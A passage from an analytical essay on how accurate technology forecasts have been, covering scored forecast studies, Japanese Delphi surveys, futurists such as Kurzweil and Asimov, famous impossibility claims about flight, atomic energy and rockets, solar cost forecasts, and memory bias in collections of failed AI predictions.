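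| Military writers, 1990s | 81 | Ten US Army scientists | A working system existed somewhere | 76% (average mark) |
| Medical experts, 2001 | 17 | Medical panels, partly the same people | Estimate was at least roughly right | 88% |
| *Technology Review*, 2001–2005 | 33 | One researcher, using market reports | Market above $10 billion | 12% |

Of the 423 forecasts on all subjects that Mullins's team analysed, 152 (36%) came true within the window, and 236 (56%) had come true at some time. Dropping the deadline therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. That is more than half the gap between 36% and Japan's 70%, and partial credit could plausibly account for the rest.

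Direct links between brains and computers count as a failure under one definition of arrival and a success under another. *Technology Review* named them as a breakthrough in 2001, and Funk counts them as a failure because their market was still below $1 billion. Japanese experts forecast in 1992 that somebody would develop such a link by 2020. The 2009 panels decided that this had already partly happened, so in Japan the technology counted as a success, eleven years early.

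Three figures in the table are relevant to how often a technology arrives close to a date that experts set more than ten years in advance: 14% from Fye and colleagues, 37% from Mullins, and Albright's 45% for Kahn and Wiener, whose deadline was the end of the century. Promises of this kind fail more often than they succeed. Most of them came from panels, agencies and research institutes. The lists include few promises by companies that were trying to raise money, and those promises could easily have done worse.

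### Do promises run late?

The online essay *Futurism's Track Record* reports its author's impression, after reading many old predictions, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often expected it too soon.

The two studies that measured the errors, by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins five years later, both found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. For most of the methods with a reasonable number of cases, the average error was no more than about a year and a half in either direction. The exception was expert judgement, where events came on average more than six years earlier than the experts had said.

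A forecast's error in years can be measured only if the event has happened, so Mullins's averages cover the 236 forecasts that had come true and leave out the other 187. Of the 236, 152 were on time and 84 were early or late. Even if all 84 were early, more than twice as many forecasts had not come true.

Some of the 187 were about growth rates or conditions that would continue, rather than late technologies, and the team did not look for a later date if a condition failed to hold. But of the 58 expert forecasts, nearly all of which were RAND's, 39 had not come true. RAND's panel looks too pessimistic when judged only by what arrived, but far too optimistic when judged by the full list.

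Two other things make arrivals look earlier than they should. Mullins was writing in 2018, so a forecast for 2015 could be at most three years late, but there was no such limit on how early it could be. Some technologies counted as early also existed before the forecasts. RAND's panel expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, and the team pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942, though the panel presumably meant something else.

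Promised technologies that arrived came early about as often as late, so the common belief that promised technologies come late is wrong about this group. It is closer to the truth about promises in general, because when one fails, the technology usually still hasn't arrived.

### Cancer, cloning and fusion

Two topics from the Japanese surveys went wrong in opposite directions. One was a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body, or metastasising. Experts kept putting it off:

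| Survey | Forecast for preventing metastasis |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |
| 2009 | 2023, with general clinical use by 2032 |

Some surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. In each of the first four surveys, the goal was 15 to 21 years away. The 1977 survey forecast practical use. The closest equivalent in the 2009 survey is general clinical use, and its forecast date is 39 years later, although only 32 years had passed between the surveys.

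The other topic was cloning an animal from an ordinary body cell. In *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) from NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that runs the surveys, experts expected this to become possible for livestock in 2015. In February 1997, just after they had filled in the questionnaire, scientists announced that they had done it with a sheep named Dolly. The forecast was therefore already 18 years out when the survey was published that June. Experts in 1971 had come much closer, giving 2000 as the date for a similar technique in laboratory animals.

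Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the range of opinion and so doesn't show the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. The error was also typical of life-science forecasts. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to arrive after 2010, but 29 of them had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where experts also expected long waits, only one or two topics came early.

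Fusion power has been more like cancer metastasis than cloning. Physicists first considered it as a power source in the 1920s, and the most widely used reactor design, the tokamak, dates from the 1950s. Funk notes that many scientists and engineers are still optimistic about fusion. The predicted wait has varied. Bhabha allowed 20 years and then 18, RAND's more cautious panel allowed 36, and today's companies promise electricity between 2028 and the early 2030s.

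The first three promises all failed, even RAND's cautious one. But these are only a few well-known forecasts, and calculating a failure rate for fusion would require a complete list. The earlier failures also don't settle whether the new promises will be kept. The companies making them have decades of results that Bhabha did not have, but they also need to impress investors. Their deadlines are short, so we will soon find out whether they succeed.

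### Individual futurists

Panels and agencies tend to make cautious forecasts. Professional futurists make bolder ones, and the people who have scored those forecasts disagree about how accurate they were.

In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the cases himself. Most of them had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. For the three he could score properly, he found that Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

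Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with 86% accuracy. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, gave that figure in an article, based on 127 of 147 predictions being correct or "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that the article cited and found 59 predictions clear enough to rate, of which he judged 4 correct. One of the failed predictions was that a typewriter would take dictation by 1985. Luu also describes how Kurzweil moved his dates. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

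In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky judges past forecasters much less harshly. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether poor past results were a reason to ignore forecasts about advanced AI. He commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction and not for being right. Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' published non-fiction, and found hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky then looked at those that reached at least 30 years ahead.

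By Karnofsky's count, Asimov was right about half the time, often on points that were far from obvious. In 1964, for example, he wrote that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein was right around 35% of the time, and Karnofsky considers Heinlein's record bad. Karnofsky was at first impressed that Heinlein had expected the common cold to remain uncured, but then found another passage in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer it.

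Luu and Karnofsky were scoring different people, so both sets of figures could be right. But Luu also reviewed Arb's work and objected to how Karnofsky had used it. Arb had sorted the predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages, while Luu thinks near misses should count as wrong. Luu would also not have scored some of the predictions that Arb marked as right, such as one that something "may well" happen and a passage about computers in sport that was mostly questions.

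He accepts, however, that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he scored himself. His criticism lowers Karnofsky's percentages but leaves them far above 7%.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree more sharply about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky rates somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky relied partly on a project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of all the votes, 12% were for "true". Luu argues that this number means very little, because the volunteers chose which predictions to rate. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", and 32 rounded to "false".

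Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good score, and that readers have to judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. Luu also relies on his own judgment of difficulty. Karnofsky gives Heinlein little credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel. Luu observes that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that the economy would not collapse, and that the bold predictions that made him famous failed.

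## How often "impossible" has been wrong

Nobody appears to have compiled a complete list of impossibility claims, so nobody knows what share of them have failed. Lists of scored forecasts don't help much, because the people who commissioned them wanted to know what would arrive and when. Scientists who think something is impossible usually work on something else, and they rarely write down why. They often go on record only because somebody asks, as when a society of flying enthusiasts invited a famous physicist to join, or when reporters questioned an astronomer at an airport.

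We can still examine the famous denials to see what each speaker ruled out and why it happened anyway. A few surveys and sets of forecasts recorded experts' doubts more systematically, and they give a rough idea of how often such doubts are justified.

### Aeroplanes

In December 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, the new honorary secretary of the Aeronautical Society in London, invited the physicist Lord Kelvin to become a member. Kelvin declined, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing good from any of the trials he had heard of. Pritchard reprints the letter in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. Kelvin gave no reason for his doubt, so readers could judge it only by his reputation. The Wright brothers flew seven years later, on 17 December 1903.

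Baden-Powell's forecast was more accurate. In April 1897 he wrote that aerial navigation would "very probably" be prominent in the next great war, and he asked what Londoners would say when they saw an enemy aircraft carrying dynamite over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915.

Unlike Kelvin, the astronomer Simon Newcomb explained his reasoning at length. In September 1901, he argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly first, and he expected the first success to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

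His arithmetic was right, but it doesn't rule out large aeroplanes. A wing's lift grows with its area and with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can stay up if it flies about 41% faster. That takes more engine power per kilogram, which was a serious difficulty in 1901, but engines were getting lighter. Inventors also didn't have to scale up small machines exactly. Newcomb wanted a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. The Wrights got their stiffness from two layers of wood and cloth braced with wire. In 1911, after a young pilot flew from St Louis to New York by way of Chicago, Scientific American wondered what Newcomb would have said about a machine that involved no new forces or materials.

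Newcomb also doubted that aeroplanes would be useful. He thought a flying machine would get a Bostonian to New York no more quickly or cheaply than the train, and that any engine failure would be fatal. In an article of 22 October 1903, quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how a pilot would ever stop, since losing speed would make him fall "a dead mass". According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the same article, he still considered the problem of size more fundamental and called it a law of nature. The Wrights flew eight weeks after the article. Pilots land by gliding down and losing their last speed close to the ground. Otto Lilienthal had been gliding in Germany since 1891, and Newcomb could have learned this from published work.

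The Wrights were no better at predicting when people would fly. Aviation Quotations reprints a 1908 speech in which Wilbur admitted telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

### Atomic energy

Newspapers and journals printed different versions of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he dismissed anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". With that condition, the remark was true. The Times left the condition out and had him dismiss anyone who looked for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints that version. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.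 The remark should count as a failed denial only in its unconditional form.

Rutherford never doubted that the energy was there. He had written about the enormous store of it in atoms as early as 1904. What he denied was that anyone could get it out at a profit, and he had good measurements to support this. Two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused one. With protons of one million electronvolts each, the energy spent for every unit gained was

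(100,000,000 × 1 million) ÷ 17 million ≈ 6 million.

Other physicists had ideas for closing this gap. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley called it "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to keep improving his aim. He was right to keep an open mind, but better aim was not the solution. Lev Landau in the Soviet Union came much closer to it in 1934. He thought that atomic energy looked like science fiction as long as physicists used charged particles, but that they would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons triggered the release of more neutrons.

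Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. In January 1936 Rutherford said in a public lecture that they opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists in Chicago started a chain reaction nine years after Rutherford's 1933 remark, and in 1951, eighteen years after it, a reactor in Idaho generated electricity.

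Badash and colleagues collected what many scientists said about atomic energy before anyone knew whether it was feasible. Of those they cite from 1933 to 1938, about eight were doubtful, including Einstein and Niels Bohr, and about six were hopeful or undecided. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. We can't get a failure rate from this group, because the historians chose a technology they knew had worked. Still, eminent physicists disagreed, so a reader in 1936 could not have settled the question by deferring to them.

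The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was hiding his fear of atomic weapons. If so, the remark was not a forecast and should not be scored as one. This view fits with what Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, around 1930: that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But Rutherford also recommended slow neutrons to a public audience, which someone trying to hide the danger would be unlikely to do.

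*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that Enrico Fermi's first reaction to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked again, he said 10%. Fermi later led the team that built the Chicago reactor. Anyone who recorded only the word "Nuts!" would count this as a failed denial, but 10% is a respectable forecast for something that happened, because events that a good forecaster considers 10% likely should happen one time in ten.

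### Spaceflight

On 13 January 1920 the New York Times ran an editorial mocking Robert Goddard's idea of sending a rocket to the Moon. The writer thought that explosions could not speed up a rocket once it had left the atmosphere, because it would need "something better than a vacuum against which to react". The writer added that claiming otherwise meant denying a fundamental law of dynamics.

The law implies the opposite, because a rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward and needs no air to do this. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the editorial and points out that Newton published the principle in 1687. Goddard had also fired small rockets in a vacuum and described the results in the paper that the writer was mocking. German V-2 rockets reached space in 1944. The newspaper did not publish a correction until 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took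 off, when it admitted that rockets work in a vacuum and said it regretted the error. *Something Better than a Vacuum Against Which to React* quotes the correction.

The editorial was wrong about how rockets work, but it did not rule out reaching the Moon. According to the editorial, a rocket might get there if it gained enough speed before leaving the atmosphere and was aimed well.

Another critic, a Mr Morrell, objected that at 6.4 miles per second the rocket would burn up in the air. A reply in Scientific American explained that it would never go that fast in thick air. It would stay below 2,000 feet per second until it was twenty miles up, where the pressure is 1% of its value at sea level, and reach full speed only much higher. Morrell had assumed the worst possible flight plan, much as J. W. Campbell did in his 1941 calculation. These critics were not typical, since most newspapers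 were curious about Goddard's proposal or amused by it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*.

Richard Woolley's objection to space travel was about money. When he arrived in London from Sydney in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he told reporters at the airport that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". Pharos (1956), a Spectator columnist, thought he deserved a medal for saying so. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which Woolley doubted that anyone would "ever put up enough money" and asked what good space travel would do. He thought astronomers would learn much more if they spent the same amount on telescopes.

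The astronomer Mike Dworetsky defended Woolley in a letter to Times Higher Education. He pointed out that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites and had said a trip to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war". This was a good estimate, since the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion and the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Korean War. Dworetsky thinks Woolley's only mistake was failing to foresee that a great power would pay such a sum for prestige. Astronauts landed on the Moon thirteen and a half years after Woolley spoke. Nobody has refuted his remark about telescopes, and he may have been right about them.

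### Denials that have held

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposed ways to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube, or any machine that its inventor described as a perpetual motion machine. The three geometrical problems must be solved with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

The Academy was right about all four, but in 1775 it had no proof and relied on more than seventy years of reading bad submissions. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can trisect every angle or double the cube with a compass and straightedge. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines, in the 1840s. Squaring a circle of radius 1 requires constructing a line of length √π. A compass and straightedge can produce only lengths that follow from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication,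 division and square roots, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not a number of this kind.

These proofs are also narrower than they sound. The proof that some angles can't be trisected applies only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it, so a carpenter can still divide an angle into thirds.

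The theory of relativity rules out signals faster than light. If such signals existed, some observers would see them arrive before they were sent, and two people could arrange to receive the answer to a question before asking it. In September 2011, physicists in Italy reported an apparent violation, in which neutrinos from Geneva arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team later traced most of the error to a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

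Newcomb could point out that he had been right to deny that explosions in the sky would bring rain, though few people remember the episode. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to test the idea, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called it absurd. Newcomb sided with the scientists because rain needs a supply of moist air, which bombs don't provide.

One denial from 1950 is still undecided. *Exploring the Solar System*, a newspaper article, said that rockets might leave the solar system but that no human would live long enough to reach even the nearest star. The Voyager 1 probe entered interstellar space in 2012, and no human has travelled beyond the Moon's neighbourhood, so both parts of the forecast have held up so far.

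### Does the reason for a denial predict its fate?

If some of the four usual reasons for calling something impossible are stronger than others, claims based on proofs and physical laws should hold up, while those based on engineering or cost should often turn out wrong.

| Reason given | Denial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Squaring the circle with compass and straightedge | Stands |
| Proof | A program that can tell whether any program will halt | Stands |
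| Physical law | Perpetual motion | Stands |
| Physical law | Signals faster than light | Stands |
| Physical law | Newcomb on flying machines large enough for a man | Failed within about two years |
| Physical law | The New York Times on rockets in a vacuum | Already wrong when printed |
| Physical measurements | Rutherford on atomic power, without his condition | Failed in nine years |
| Engineering | Babbage's biographer on the analytical engine | Failed by the 1940s |
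| Engineering | Campbell on the weight of a Moon rocket | Failed |
| Engineering | Human travel to the stars | Stands so far |
| Cost or demand | Woolley on trips to the Moon | Failed in thirteen years |
| Cost or demand | The Post Office engineer on telephones in Britain | Failed |
| Cost or demand | Teller on economic fusion power before 2000 | Held |

The proofs held, but appeals to physical law have a mixed record. Newcomb and the editorial writer both believed that a law of nature supported them. A careful reader could have found both mistakes at the time, Newcomb's from Lilienthal's glides and the editorial writer's from Newton's laws, so we can say that they misused reliable laws without relying on hindsight. Rutherford's mistake was harder to catch, because the crucial discovery was still five years away and the only warning was in his own wording.

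A better test is whether the argument rules out a result or only a method. Conservation of energy applies to every machine. Newcomb's argument applied only to exact enlargements of a small machine, and Rutherford's only to firing charged particles at a target.

Denials based on engineering and cost fail more often in the table, but the table is a poor sample because of survivorship bias. It includes denials about the Moon and the telephone because they became famous for being wrong. The table can show how denials fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

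### Experts who answer "never"

The Japanese Delphi surveys come closest to recording claims of impossibility systematically. For NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), about 2,300 experts answered questions on 858 topics. They could predict that a topic would be realized in one of several periods up to 2035, or in "2036 or later", or answer "Will not be realized". Because the last two answers were separate, an expert who chose "Will not be realized" was claiming that the topic was impossible, not just that it would take a long time.

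Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which is to take the topics for which many experts chose "never" and count how many have arrived since.

Even a good test would mostly cover technologies that already looked feasible, because the organisers generally picked topics they thought could arrive by 2035. The Delphi method would also reduce the number of "never" answers. Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, warn that specialists involved in a development are often too optimistic about it, and they recommend asking well-informed people who don't work on it. They also note that the method pushes people towards the majority view, so some experts who answered "never" in the first round may have changed their answer after seeing what everyone else thought.

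The older Japanese surveys allow a cruder estimate. Experts found in 2009 that about 70% of the topics in the surveys from 1971 to 1992 had at least partly come true, so a forecaster who had answered "never" to every topic would already have been wrong on about 70% of them. That rate is high, but optimists had chosen the topics, which may have raised it.

### Kahn and Wiener's long shots

After 100 "very likely" innovations, Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities" and ten "far-out" ones. These 35 items show what happened to ideas that two professional futurists thought would probably not arrive by 2000, though the two men did not call them impossible.

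Here is a rough scoring of what existed in 2000, with partial credit wherever there was a reasonable case for it.

| List | Status in 2000 | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely | Partly arrived (5) | Growing new limbs and organs; effective treatment for most mental illnesses; conceiving and nurturing foetuses in the laboratory; automated highways; moving pavements for local transport |
| Less likely | Not arrived (20) | "True" artificial intelligence; practical fusion; room-temperature superconductors; rockets for ordinary transport; close control of heredity; suspended animation; materials near their theoretical strength; mammals that breathe liquid; direct input into memory; brains boosted by computers; lifespans of 100 to 150 years; chemical control of character or intelligence; large bases on the Moon or planets; extremely cheap electricity; proof of extrasensory perception; planetary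 engineering; modifying the solar system; a drug like the "soma" of *Brave New World*; technological telepathy; direct control of thoughts |
| Far-out | Not arrived (10) | Lifespans well over 150 years; almost complete genetic control; a modified human species; antigravity; interstellar travel; electricity ten times cheaper still; routine use of extrasensory perception; artificial plants and animals; lifelong immunity to nearly all diseases; large colonies on the Moon or planets |

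The partial successes are very limited. Doctors had been using laboratory fertilisation to conceive babies since 1978, but no laboratory could sustain a foetus until birth. Engineers had demonstrated an automated highway in California in 1997, but no commuters were using one.

If we treat both lists as predictions that these things would not arrive by 2000, none of the 35 predictions clearly failed, and five (14%) failed on a generous reading. By comparison, Albright found that more than half of the "very likely" innovations had not arrived in time. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about the innovations they expected but good at telling likely ones from unlikely ones.

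Doubting these items was usually right, partly because of the deadline. Thirty-three years is too short to show that something will never happen, and the first item on the less likely list was "true" artificial intelligence. Some of the far-out possibilities may also be physically impossible, in which case doubting them would be right under any deadline. Doubting everything would have been wrong about 70% of the time on the Japanese topics and at most 14% of the time on these items, and much of the difference comes from which items were listed.

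### The price of solar power

Experts can also be far too pessimistic about a technology that already exists. CleanTechnica's *Just The Facts* (2022) describes a comparison of more than 2,900 forecasts of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average forecast was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year.

Over ten years these rates lead to very different prices. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost

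- 100 × 0.974¹⁰ ≈ $77 in 2020 at the average forecast rate
- 100 × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ $54 at 6% a year
- 100 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ $20 at the actual rate.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) made the comparison in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They write that most energy-economy models have underestimated how quickly renewable energy improves, and so have overestimated the cost of switching to it. Forecasters have been slow to adjust. According to pv magazine, a later study found that about half of the projections for 2050 put the cost of solar power at or above its 2023 level. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) also describes many recent projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

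*The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests several causes. Modellers may have relied on old data, and many did not use learning curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it people have already made. Some also limited how much solar power could be installed or set a floor below which its price could not fall. Setting a price floor amounts to claiming that lower prices are impossible, because the model can't predict them until somebody changes the floor, however cheap the panels become.

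Social pressure may have contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that the cost of something will drop 80% in ten years. The cost of solar power fell by almost exactly that much between 2010 and 2020. Gambhir also warned that prices might still hit real floors, and solar prices rose in early 2021 when an important raw material became expensive.

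Chance can't explain why all of the more than 2,900 forecasts were too pessimistic. But the forecasts were far from independent, since modellers often share data and assumptions, and they all covered one technology over one decade. People also study solar forecasts because the price of solar fell so much, so a fair test would include technologies that cost more than expected, such as nuclear power. The solar record is good evidence that whole groups of experts can be too cautious, but we can't use it to estimate how often they are.

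### Ruling out every route

Predictions that something will never be built are logically suspect because they assume that every method will fail, including methods nobody has thought of yet, while an inventor needs only one that works. Rutherford's team, for example, knew about charged particles, but nobody had yet thought of uranium fission.

The usual reply is that there are also obstacles nobody has thought of. Fusion researchers in the 1950s, for example, did not expect hot gas to leak out of their magnetic fields in so many ways. If unknown obstacles are as likely as unknown routes, the unknowns are no reason to favour either side.

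A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose a technology can be reached by n separate routes, each route has k steps, and each step works with probability q. A route succeeds only if all its steps do, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ⁿ

With ten steps on each route, this gives:

| Chance that each step works | One route | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
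| 70% | 3% | 25% |

Having more routes to an invention always makes it more likely, and harder steps always make it less likely. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of each step in one long plan will be much too pessimistic if there are nine other plans, and one who counts all ten plans but forgets how difficult the steps are will be much too optimistic.

In the model, the routes fail independently, but real ones seldom do. If every route also depends on the same additional requirement, which is met with probability c, the overall chance of success must be multiplied by c. If a physical law forbids the result, c is zero and adding more routes doesn't help. This is why so many inventors have failed to build a perpetual motion machine.

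Once engineers get past an obstacle, they can usually tell others how, so it stays solved, while new routes keep appearing. Unknown obstacles are therefore a strong reason to doubt a promise that a technology will arrive within ten years, but a weaker reason to say it will never arrive, unless the same obstacle blocks every route.

Newcomb thought that a long history of failure was evidence of such an obstacle. He rejected the argument that past wonders show that nothing is impossible, at least for "a wonder long sought and never found". His example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible. Newcomb's argument is good when the searchers' tools stay the same, and a compass in 1800 could do no more than one in ancient Greece. Would-be aviators had also failed for centuries, but most had no light engines, and by 1901 engines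 were getting better every year.

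## Which predictions are remembered

Most people who argue from past predictions know them only as quotations. Somebody asked an expert for an opinion, an editor printed part of the answer, other writers repeated it, and eventually someone put it on a list. At each stage people drop some predictions, and the ones that make good stories are more likely to be kept.

### From remark to quotation

Kelvin and Woolley went on record because somebody asked them, and the people who choose whom to ask often prefer confident speakers. The behavioural scientist Jerker Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, gives the example of television sports pundits, for whom attracting viewers matters much more than being right about the next game. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong* reports that the more accurate forecasters in the psychologist Philip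 Tetlock's research were "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess", and such diffidence can't help them get invited to comment.

Editors then shorten the expert's words, as The Times did when it dropped the condition from Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Fermi's "Nuts!" is easier to fit in a headline than his 10% estimate.

Whether other writers repeat a prediction depends on how it turned out. A failed denial makes a complete story, in which an eminent person confidently says something can't be done and a machine then proves them wrong. A correct denial lacks an event to complete the story. The 1950 newspaper article that said no human would live to reach the nearest star has been right for 76 years, and hardly anyone has heard of it. When a promised technology arrives, it becomes an ordinary product. Kahn and Wiener were right in 1967 about satellite broadcasts to the home,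 but people who watch satellite television don't think of it as a forecast that came true. People remember failed promises only while they still want the technology. They still joke about flying cars, but few complain that they never got the worldwide ISDN network that Japanese experts expected by 2004.

### The failure rate among remembered predictions

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let f be the true failure rate of some kind of prediction, m the chance that people remember a failure, and k the chance that they remember a success. For a denial, success means that nobody built the thing. The failure rate among the remembered predictions is then

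fm / (fm + (1 − f)k)

Here are two cases with invented numbers, each starting from 1,000 predictions:

| | Denials | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (f) | 5% | 70% |
| Chance that people remember a failure (m) | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that people remember a success (k) | 1% | 2% |
| Remembered failures | 30 | 35 |
| Remembered successes | 9.5 | 6 |
| Failure rate among remembered predictions | 76% | 85% |

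In this example, promises fail 14 times as often as denials, but they would seem about equally unreliable to anyone relying on memory. Nearly all of the distortion comes from denials, because a failed denial is 60 times as memorable as a correct one, while a failed promise is only two and a half times as memorable as a kept one.

Only the ratio of m to k affects the result, so the formula also works backwards. Suppose that 90% of the denials a well-read person can recall turned out wrong. The true failure rate could be almost anything:

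| How many times more memorable a failure is (m ÷ k) | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 60 | 13% |
| 200 | 4% |

Nobody appears to have measured m or k for technology predictions, so nobody can correct a remembered rate this way. The bias can also run in the other direction. Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86%, while Luu puts it at 7%, and part of that gap could come from admirers remembering his hits.

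### Lists of bad predictions

In a book or web page of failed predictions, k is zero, so the failure rate is 100% whatever the true rate was. Such lists are still useful for finding out which failures people like to repeat. *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, a list on the University of Notre Dame's website, has 20 entries. The news site Quartz published another 20. Here is a rough classification of both, with "denial" used loosely to include predictions that a technology would flop:

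| List | Denials | Promises | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectacularly incorrect predictions* | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Quartz | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Some entries could be classified differently. Nicholas Negroponte's 2010 prediction that physical books would be dead within five years counts here as a promise about e-books. The four entries under "other" are about the Beatles, share prices, nuclear war and the productivity of people working from home.

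Only three of the 27 denials are claims that something can't be done: Kelvin's and Newcomb's on aeroplanes, and one about rockets leaving the atmosphere that the Notre Dame list credits to the New York Times in 1936. Nearly all the others are about whether people would want something that already existed or that engineers clearly could make. Time magazine's entry from 1966 reads, "Remote shopping, while entirely feasible, will flop." These lists are better evidence that experts misjudge customers than that they misjudge physics, though people often cite them for the latter.

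Quartz attributes the failures mainly to experts treating existing constraints as permanent. But the Academy of Sciences in Paris also treated constraints as permanent when it stopped examining perpetual motion machines, and it was right. Without correct denials for comparison, a reader can't tell whether this assumption leads to mistakes or is part of every denial. Some of Quartz's explanations are also wrong about the history. It says Kelvin and Newcomb both reasoned that steam engines were too heavy for flight, but Kelvin's 1896 letter gave no reason, and Newcomb's main argument was about size.

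How a list selects predictions can determine what it finds. jakecuth (2026), a personal website, collects 82 technology predictions that each named a year, and concludes that smart people consistently underestimate how long hard technologies take. The list excludes anyone who said "never", because they named no year. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 forecasters, all but one of whom expected things too soon. This is weak evidence of optimism, because a forecaster who misses a deadline has almost always expected the thing too soon. Keenable warns that its sample is "not a census".

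### Two AI collections from 2026

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) holds 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026. Patrick Grady created it, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*. The purpose stated in the preface is "neither ridicule nor vindication". Visitors can filter the forecasts by status, but the only choices are "Closed (falsified)" and "Open". There is no category for forecasts that came true, so every closed forecast is a failure by definition. The first 19 entries are all promises, of which 17 are closed and two are open.

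Some entries are closed because the Archive read the predictions strictly. In 2017 Masayoshi Son predicted that computers would beat people on IQ tests within a year and that the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed our own, would come within 30 years. The Archive files the whole statement under "Singularity" and closed it in 2018, although the 30 years run until 2047. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, so the Archive set a deadline of 2021.

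Successes do count in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In spite of the title, it contained only 11 forecasts on 4 September 2026, and five of them had been settled. One was right: that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Four were wrong:

- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
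- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

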